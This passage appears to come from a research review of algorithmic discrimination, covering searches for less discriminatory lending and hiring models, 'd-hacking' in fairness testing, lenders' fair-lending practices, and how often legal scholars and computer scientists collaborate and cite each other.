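The hiring example has 200 men and 100 women, of whom 170 can do the job and 130 cannot. With λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.77 × 0.10 = 0.92. A perfect shortlist would include 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Adding ten women who can't do the job would equalise the rates but reduce its usefulness by 10/130, or 0.08. The actual tool scores 0.71 − 0.12 = 0.59, so a company with such a tool cannot claim that equal selection rates would necessarily make it less useful. But the theorem assumes that we know who can do the job. It proves that a better shortlist exists, but not that a model could learn to produce it.

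Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-complete even with full information, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But they also prove that a company with full information can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the very best model is therefore a weak excuse.

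In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained models on the Adult and German Credit datasets, drew up to 100 at a time, and chose the one with the smallest disparity on a separate evaluation set. They then measured the chosen model's disparity on a third set of data. On Adult, the disparity fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression models became less useful. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records and had little disparity to begin with, there was no significant reduction.

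In this experiment on the Adult dataset, the random forest with the smallest disparity on the evaluation set also had the smallest disparity on the third set in only 30% to 37% of trials. A company that honestly carries out its duty to search will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Black, Koepke and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence against the company. A court weighing such evidence should ask what the company knew when it made the choice.

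Researchers also disagree about whether an alternative can be acceptable if it is less accurate for one group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, but requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups. Model B in the loan example would fail this requirement because it makes correct decisions about three of the five men, and Model A about four. Black, Koepke and colleagues consider overall accuracy, so they would accept Model B.

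### Finding an alternative or ruling one out

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can either find a less discriminatory alternative or prove that none exists within a defined set of models. Gillis is a law professor, and Meursault is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

If a default costs a lender three times as much as it earns from a successful loan, it should approve only people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. Its profit depends on both kinds of error, rejecting people who would repay and approving people who would default, so an alternative model with the same overall accuracy could earn it less. To meet the lender's needs, the alternative must reject no larger a share of people who would repay, and approve no larger a share of people who would default,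 than the original model does.

The method uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It is applied to linear models, which add up weighted facts about each applicant and approve anyone above a cut-off. For each applicant, the program records a 1 if the model makes a mistake and a 0 otherwise. It then searches for the weights that produce the smallest disparity while staying within both error limits, tracking the smallest disparity found so far and the smallest that could still be possible. When the two are equal, the program has proved that no linear model within those limits can produce a smaller disparity on those data.

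Gillis and colleagues tested the program in 18 audits, combining three public datasets, two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. They measured disparity by how often the model wrongly rejected members of each group. The program found a less discriminatory alternative in every audit and proved that it had found the best linear model in 14. In one audit, the disparity fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

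On new data, the alternatives still reduced the disparity in 15 of the 18 audits. But the alternative kept both error rates at or below the original model's in only two of those 15 audits, and it had a higher false positive rate in 12. A lender could reasonably object that many of these models would cost it money.

A failed search does not rule out a less discriminatory alternative, because the search covers only linear models with the given features and data. Another type of model, or more information about applicants, might still produce one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as variations of one type, using mortgage lending as its example.

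### D-hacking

The more models a company tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks fair by luck. Suppose it tests 100 models that all have a true disparity of 10 percentage points, and the standard error of each measurement is three points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking model will typically appear to have a disparity of only two or three points. In practice, similar models tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect.

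Black, Gillis and Hall call this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, in *D-Hacking*. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until they get a statistically significant result. A company can d-hack deliberately or by accident.

Researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using Fairlearn to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time dividing the records differently into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of any other type. But on one of the ten divisions its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company could report only that result and make logistic regression look like the least discriminatory option.

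Changing the population can have a similar effect. In another test, a logistic regression model trained on data from central Boston had a gap of 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby. These experiments show how easily d-hacking could happen, but they don't measure how often companies do it.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend measuring disparity on several splits of the data and reporting the uncertainty, as developers already do for accuracy. They also want companies to decide in advance how they will test for fairness and to record every test. Vendors should provide a simple tool that lets customers check a model on their own applicants. In closely regulated industries, the regulator could test models on a confidential dataset and update it so that companies could not gradually learn to pass the test.

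Some researchers argue that a company claiming to have removed a disparity should face the same kind of statistical scrutiny as a plaintiff alleging one.

### How lenders search in practice

Lending is the best place to see whether this research reaches companies, because American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team dedicated to preventing discrimination.

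Lenders searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly because of government supervision. Financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain. One bank's lawyer said the bank searched more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of being sued.

Lenders usually begin by checking whether any input is a protected characteristic or a close substitute for one. They then compare outcomes between groups for the models that most affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates. If the disparity is large enough, many look for an alternative model.

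Most lenders use drop-one analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. For a model with 50 inputs, this produces only 50 alternatives. It also works poorly when other inputs carry the same information, and several interviewees considered it inadequate for modern models. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

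Lenders disagree about how much performance to give up for a less discriminatory model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some accept an alternative within the original model's margin of error, or one that still beats the company's previous model, while others accept no loss. One specialist told Black, Bogen and colleagues that modellers would object to a difference of 0.000001 in a standard performance score. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. Business executives usually make the final decision and can reject the fair-lending team's advice.

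The law brings lawyers and modellers into the same process, but lenders often restrict what the two groups can tell each other. Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build models because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. One lender told its modellers to change a model but did not let them see the test results showing what was wrong with it. Another gave its modellers a tool that estimated the disparity, but limited how often they could use it in case they worked out applicants' race from repeated tests. One engineer left a job partly because the company would not let modellers consider fairness during development.

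Some lenders have found ways around this problem. At one, the lawyers allowed modellers to use demographic data to compare candidate models, as long as the data did not directly shape an individual model. Others let the modellers finish their most accurate version and then test it themselves. Regulators' vague guidance made such experiments possible, but it also let less willing lenders keep old methods and focus on documenting their justifications. A fair-lending team that had told examiners its methods were adequate had little reason to admit that a new method was better.

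The interviewees do not represent the whole industry. None came from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and they may have described their employers' practices too favourably. Four of the six researchers had also helped write the argument for a duty to search, although they report many failures in the system they studied.

Supervision has weakened since the interviews. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Courts have consistently held that the Act itself covers disparate impact, so lenders can still face lawsuits. But the bank lawyer who worried more about examinations than lawsuits also said "we wouldn't even do this review" without the legal risk.

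## How often the two communities write together and cite each other

Some of the best-known research on algorithmic discrimination has authors from both computer science and law. A computer scientist and a law professor wrote the critique of the four-fifths rule as a design target, a law professor helped develop the search for less discriminatory linear models, and the tax-audit team included researchers from computer science, economics and law. These examples don't show how common such collaboration is.

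Five studies of the literature are relevant, but none reports what share of papers on algorithmic discrimination have both a legal scholar and a computer scientist as authors, or how often each field cites the other in this literature.

### What a proper count needs

Counting joint papers requires a collection that includes law journals. A search limited to scientific databases would find conference papers that computer scientists invited a lawyer to join, but would miss law review articles that lawyers invited a computer scientist to join. Citations are even harder to collect because software usually traces them by matching reference lists, while American law reviews put references in footnotes and often publish without DOIs, the digital identifiers that databases use to recognise an article.

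A researcher counting collaborations also has to decide who is a lawyer and who is a computer scientist. Andrew Selbst, who designed circuits before he went to law school, could count as either or both. A paper by one person with both kinds of training isn't a collaboration between the two fields, and neither is a paper by two computer scientists who discuss a statute.

Even an accurate rate of co-authorship between the fields is hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance. Suppose every paper in a collection has two authors, and 80% of the authors are computer scientists and 20% legal scholars. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, 32% of the papers would have one of each (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A measured rate of 8%, a quarter of that, would suggest that researchers avoid co-authors from the other field. But if only 5% of the authors were legal scholars, the rate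 expected by chance would be 9.5%, and a measured rate of 8% would mean that field had little effect on whom they wrote with.

Citations need a baseline too, because long papers cite more and famous papers attract more citations. A common formula for the number of citations to expect from one paper to another is:

references in the citing paper × citations received by the cited paper / all citations in the collection

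If a technical paper has 40 references, a legal article has received 100 citations, and the collection holds 20,000 citations, the expected number of citations from the paper to the article is 0.2. Adding up this figure for every pair of technical paper and legal article gives the total expected if field made no difference. The researcher would then repeat the sum for citations from law to computer science, since citations may go in only one direction.

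### What the literature reviews leave out

Lenders and Oloo included legal sources, so their 1,570 papers are a better starting point than most. They say in their abstract that they will examine how the two fields approach fairness "independently or in collaboration". But they report no rate of co-authorship, and their comparison leaves out the papers they labelled as mixed, in which at least one author listed both law and computer science as main areas of expertise.

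The two reviewers have made their data public, but a co-authorship rate calculated from the same labels would probably be too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers had a mixed label, and in 60 of them the only "lawyer" was a computer scientist who had listed law as an interest. The apparent rate would be 10%, but the true rate would be 4%. Someone would have to check the mixed labels by hand to get a usable figure.

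Dehal and colleagues noticed that some of their 97 papers had authors from different fields, such as software engineering and health, but did not say how many.

Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, examined co-authorship more closely. They assembled 692 papers on AI bias and mapped the links between 2,502 authors to see which countries work together, not which disciplines. Researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, for example, had written 29 of the papers jointly. The sources they list are five scientific and engineering databases, including IEEE Xplore and Scopus, and the proceedings of the FAccT conference. None of these specialises in law, so the legal scholars among the authors would mostly be people who already publish in technical outlets.

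Their main finding is that a few countries and papers dominate the field. The first author was in the United States for 48.7% of all papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness, where researchers develop the definitions and methods that others apply to health care or language models. The median paper had nine citations, but the average was 93.5 because a few papers had very many.

When researchers measure the divide between law and computer science, their baseline for co-authorship should account for country. A computer scientist in India has little reason to write with an expert on Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, even if both are open to working with other disciplines. Researchers should also report how many different papers each field cites from the other, as well as the total number of citations, because a few famous papers can account for most of the total.

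Shrestha and colleagues also compared how often papers in their collection cited each other with how often those papers were cited overall in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Papers on general fairness had about 28 citations overall for each one from within the collection, and papers on health had about 77. These ratios do not measure how often lawyers cite technical work, because a citation from outside the collection may come from another computer scientist.

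### FAccT, a conference for both fields

FAccT accepts work from law as well as computer science, so joint papers should be easier to find there than in most places. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified 224 papers and extended abstracts from its first four years, 2018 to 2021, by field. It put 61.3% under science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 9.9%, or about 22 papers, under law.

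A paper could have more than one label, so anywhere from zero to 22 papers could have counted as both law and STEM. The labels also describe what a paper contains, not who wrote it, so a paper in which a law professor and a computer scientist proved a theorem might count only as STEM. The 9.9% therefore shows that legal work was a small part of the conference, but not how much of it was joint work.

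A paper's vocabulary is a poor guide to its authors' fields. In a separate analysis, Laufer and colleagues used a program to find sets of words that tend to occur together, and one set included "legal", "law", "discrimination" and "rights". The paper most strongly associated with these words was a case study of an audit of candidate-screening software, and its first author, Christo Wilson, is a computer scientist. Computer scientists who audit a hiring tool have to write about the law even if no lawyer is on the team.

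The team also used citations to group the literature. They collected the FAccT papers and every paper that cited or was cited by them, then used a program to find groups whose members cite one another more than the chance formula predicts. None of the ten largest groups was about law. They included fairness in machine learning, explainability, privacy and security, and a broad group covering social science, ethics and accountability.

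The lack of a law group could mean that there were too few legal papers to form one, or that they were scattered among the other groups because people from other fields read them. Some evidence supports the second, more hopeful explanation. Selbst, by then a legal scholar, wrote the most-cited paper in the social science group, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, with computer scientists and social scientists. A large group of legal papers that mainly cited one another would have been better evidence of a divide. But the citation data were incomplete, and the version with better links between papers stopped in 2020, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

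Computer scientists kept using their usual datasets even when they shared a conference with legal scholars. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, about 14 used Adult, 13 used COMPAS and eight used German Credit. Only 23 papers used original data from the real world. The papers on accountability mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards. Few dealt with regulation or how to enforce it, where lawyers could have contributed most.

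### What FAccT's members think of the mixture

Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT, and 60 replied. They rated how far the conference had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines at an average of 3.95, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They rated the effect of reviewers' different backgrounds on peer review at an average of 3.11, where 1 meant "severely impeded" and 5 meant "significantly improved".

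Allowing for chance variation in a sample of this size, the score for exposure could be from about 3.6 to 4.3, which is clearly positive. The score for peer review could be from about 2.7 to 3.6, so on average the respondents may have seen no effect. The 6.5% reply rate is a bigger problem than chance variation, because people who like the conference, or who have a complaint about it, are more likely to answer. The survey also grouped expertise into STEM and "humanities, social sciences and arts", so lawyers' opinions do not appear separately.

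The written answers are more useful than the averages because they explain what goes wrong. Several people wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise. One person said this would create silos and that the conference should recruit reviewers from more disciplines. Another complained about people who read a handful of papers outside their area and "then think they can produce new scholarship on that basis". Another had heard colleagues speak about engineers "with true disdain".

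Acuna and Liang report in an abstract in AIES's *Poster session 4* (2021) that FAccT and its sister conference AIES had a growing influence on other computer science conferences. They compared the two with traditional computer science venues, and their abstract mentions no comparison with law journals.

### What computer scientists cite from law

The most detailed figures on citations to legal work come from a related subject, explainable AI, which tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and took their fields from the database Semantic Scholar. Jacovi assigned each author to the field in which most of their papers fell, and counted a paper as a collaboration if its authors belonged to at least two fields. Apart from 2016, an unusual year, collaborations made up a growing share of the papers.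 Researchers could use this method to study algorithmic discrimination, but they would have to report each pair of fields separately, because the growth in explainable AI could come largely from work with doctors, for example.

When computer scientists in this collection cited legal work, 44.4% of the citations went to one article, *Accountable Algorithms*. Jacovi calls it "overwhelmingly" the most cited, which is fair relative to the next two works, with 7.4% each, though its share is still less than half. When computer scientists cited philosophy, the most-cited work received 6.4% of the citations.

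The percentages in Jacovi's list of legal works are consistent with a total of 54 citations, 24 of them to *Accountable Algorithms*. A multiple of 54 would also fit, but 54 seems more likely. That would be very few citations for a collection of thousands of papers, and it would make their concentration less surprising, because one popular article can easily account for a large share of so few.

*Accountable Algorithms*, which appeared in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2017, is a product of both fields. Its first author, Joshua Kroll, is a computer scientist, and his six co-authors include the law professor Joel Reidenberg and Solon Barocas. Many of the computer scientists who cited legal work were therefore citing an article that other computer scientists had helped to write. This suggests that joint papers may be the legal writing that computer scientists are most likely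 to come across.

Semantic Scholar's labels make these figures unreliable, especially for work that crosses fields. The database classified an article on EU regulation and the "right to explanation" as mathematics, and a reply to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* as psychology. One of the ten entries listed as the most-cited legal papers is only the name of a law review. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* is missing from the ten, although a paper with 1.9% of the citations made the list. Computer scientists writing about explanations can hardly have ignored it, so the database probably put it in another field. The true number of citations to law is therefore probably higher than in Jacovi's data.

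There is even less evidence on how often lawyers cite computer scientists. Nachbar counted more than two hundred law review articles that mentioned COMPAS, which shows that lawyers followed the controversy but not how many of them read Chouldechova's proof.

### Why legal scholars often write alone

Joint papers could be rare simply because legal scholars seldom write with anyone. *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*'s online edition, analyses 67,472 articles published between 1980 and 2019 in 100 leading student-edited law reviews. The share with co-authors rose from about 5% in the early 1980s to more than 15% in 2019. Of the 5,595 legal scholars who published in these reviews in the 2010s, only 2,410 had written an article there with another legal scholar.

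Solo writing limits how many joint papers are possible. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers on algorithmic discrimination have at least one legal scholar as an author, and 85% of those have no other author. Even if a computer scientist had helped write each of the remaining 30, joint work would make up only 3% of the collection. A low rate of joint work might therefore mean only that legal scholars tend to write alone, not that they avoid computer scientists. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to measure the share of legal scholars' co-authored papers that include a computer scientist.

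The essay can't answer that question because it counts people as legal scholars only if they published more than one article in these reviews. If a law professor wrote an article with a computer scientist who never published in a law review again, the essay would apparently treat the professor as the only author. It also leaves out peer-reviewed law journals, where co-authorship is more common. Its figures are a good guide to how often law professors write with one another in law reviews, but they may miss many collaborations with computer scientists.

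The same essay casts doubt on the popular explanation that empirical legal research caused the rise in co-authorship. Earlier researchers had pointed to such research because a specialist in statistics often joins an expert in the subject. But co-authorship was already rising in the early 1980s, well before empirical work became fashionable, and some of the scholars with the most co-authors do no empirical work. If lawyers are becoming more willing to collaborate in general, partnerships with computer scientists may become more common without any special effort.

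Collaboration also depends heavily on a few people. Far more legal scholars have a very large number of co-authors than would if they chose co-authors at random. Mark Lemley, an intellectual property scholar at Stanford, had 26 co-authors in the 2010s, more than anyone else in the network. He has repeatedly hired postdoctoral researchers to work on computer science and law, according to *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* (Bestavros, Dogan and colleagues, 2022).

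### Tenure and publication

Bestavros and colleagues wrote a practical guide for universities. They brought 35 experts together in an online workshop in April 2020 and later interviewed some of them, along with other researchers. Their account shows how differently computer science and law departments reward research.

| | Law schools | Computer science departments |
|---|---|---|
| Typical publication | A long article by one author | Short papers with student co-authors |
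| Most valued outlets | Student-edited law reviews | Peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings |
| Main source of money | Tuition fees, which pay professors' salaries | Grants, which pay for research and graduate students |
| Work that counts for little | Grants, laboratory research and most publications outside law reviews | Qualitative or less technical research |

These differences matter most to researchers who don't yet have tenure, a permanent post that a university usually grants or refuses after several years. If a computer scientist and a law professor write a 60-page law review article on hiring software, it may help the law professor get tenure but do little for the computer scientist, while a short conference paper on the same work may do the opposite. One person told Bestavros and colleagues that, to other disciplines, law review articles "look like a hack job", partly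 because students choose them without peer review.

Most interviewees therefore advised junior researchers to concentrate on one field. They could do joint work on top of a full record in that field, or wait until they had tenure. One interviewee had carried on with joint work despite being told "you'd be insane to do that". A senior computer scientist advised younger colleagues to make sure their technical work could "stand by itself", whatever its legal importance.

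A joint project may also benefit one partner less than the other. Interviewees said it is hard to do original research in both fields at once. Often one person makes the new contribution while the other checks that the paper describes the law or the technology correctly. A tenure committee in the checker's field may then see nothing new in the paper.

This account of why joint work is difficult is convincing, but it comes mostly from people who succeeded at it. Researchers who tried and gave up might describe other obstacles. The account also doesn't show how many joint papers the tenure system prevents. Comparing the same researchers' publications before and after tenure would be one way to find out. If the system is the main obstacle, they should start writing with people in the other field soon after they get a permanent post.

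### University programmes

Some universities have changed their rules for people who work in two departments. At Northwestern, a joint appointee goes through a single tenure process in which the second department votes first. If the second department votes no, the home department can still keep the person full-time. The home department appoints the committee, so candidates still have good reason to publish what that department values. Georgetown's president asked departments to find partners and compete for new joint posts. Boston University created a separate faculty of computing and data sciences, which can set its own standards for hiring and promotion without having to persuade an older department to change.

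Cheaper measures can also help people find partners. Boston University's provost paid for a series of lunches at which lawyers and computer scientists described their research. The lunches grew into a regular series of talks that now includes the business school. The law school is a five-minute walk from the computer scientists' offices, which probably helped. Interviewees also thought departments of similar standing worked together more easily, because professors in a highly ranked department may take little interest in a lower-ranked one.

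Joint courses can bring the two fields together before students have careers at stake. Professors from Boston University and Berkeley taught a course called Law for Algorithms, with the same goals for students from both fields. Law students at Georgetown took a class on privacy legislation with students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bestavros and colleagues describe such programmes but do not compare what graduates went on to publish, so it is unclear how much joint research the programmes produce.

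### The CS&Law symposium

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which also runs FAccT, has held a Symposium on Computer Science and Law since 2019. Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Daniel Weitzner, a lawyer by training who works on internet policy at MIT, explain its policy in *SoK* (2025). The "and" in "Computer Science and Law" means "intersection, not union", so neither a legal article about software nor a technical paper that merely has a legal use qualifies. The 2026 call for papers requires submissions to address a problem that interests both fields, engage with the research in both, and combine them in a way that achieves more than either could alone.

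The rule also helps papers that other venues might reject. Suppose the technical and legal parts of a problem each have a known solution, but nobody knows whether the two solutions are compatible. Working that out might not be original enough for a computer science conference or a law review, but the symposium would accept it as research. This eases the tenure problem, since a joint paper no longer has to make a full contribution to each field.

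Feigenbaum and Weitzner illustrate the benefit with a paper by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim on the GDPR. The GDPR treats data as anonymous only if nobody can use them to "single out" a person, but it doesn't define the phrase precisely. Cohen and Nissim wrote a mathematical definition and tested two common techniques against it. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, always passed. K-anonymity, which makes each person's record look the same as several others, could fail. Their definition thus exposed a mistake in guidance from an EU advisory body, which had said that k-anonymity eliminated the risk of singling out. The four-fifths formula, by contrast, left out much of what the legal test required.

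Another of their examples concerns discrimination settlements. Employers and landlords often settle complaints in confidence, so regulators can't see who keeps settling. Chan, Carrel, Varia and Wang designed a law and a cryptographic system to work together. The law requires the parties to report their settlements in a form that nobody else can read, and the system uses the reports to calculate overall statistics and identify repeat offenders. The law professors needed the cryptography to guarantee secrecy, and the system would have had no use without the reporting requirement.

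Feigenbaum and Weitzner's examples also include *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which appeared in a law review three years before the first symposium, so researchers could evidently do this kind of work without a special conference. The rule applies to a paper's content, not its authors, and one of the ten examples has a single author, so even a count of everything the symposium has accepted would not measure how often lawyers and computer scientists write together.

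A lack of funding may limit the symposium's growth. Feigenbaum and Weitzner warn that researchers can no longer rely on US federal grants as they could in 2019, and suggest that technology companies might pay for more of the work. That would worry some respondents to the FAccT survey, one of whom said that certain questions are difficult to ask in industrial research.

### The case for staying in one discipline

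Much good research on algorithmic discrimination doesn't need authors from both fields. Chouldechova's proof about error rates holds regardless of the law, and a lawyer can work out who has to prove a less discriminatory alternative without training a model. Feigenbaum and Weitzner recommend existing outlets for such work, such as NeurIPS for machine learning and university journals on law and technology. They expect many junior researchers in their community to publish in a leading outlet in one discipline as well as at the symposium.

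Specialised outlets also have reviewers who can recognise a weak argument in their own field. Reviewers may accept a paper that is sound in their field but weak in the other, as when a computer scientist overlooks a doubtful reading of *Griggs* or a lawyer overlooks a badly designed experiment. A shared conference needs reviewers from both fields for every paper, and the respondents at FAccT were not convinced that this had improved the reviews. One respondent also worried that a separate conference isolates people who care about values from most other computer scientists, who would then hear less about discrimination.

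The strongest reason for joint authorship is that some mistakes are hard to see from inside one field. The programmers who treated 80% as a legal limit were skilled enough at mathematics, but they misunderstood the law, and a lawyer could have corrected them quickly. A colleague who reads a draft can make such a correction without becoming a co-author, and will usually be named only in the acknowledgements, as the statistician Richard Berk was in Mayson's article on risk assessment. Keerthana Nunna, Nicholson Price and Jonathan Tietz have used the acknowledgements in law review articles to study legal scholars' informal networks. Researchers could use the same method to study how often lawyers ask computer scientists for help, although an acknowledgement may mean a careful reading of the whole draft or a single email.
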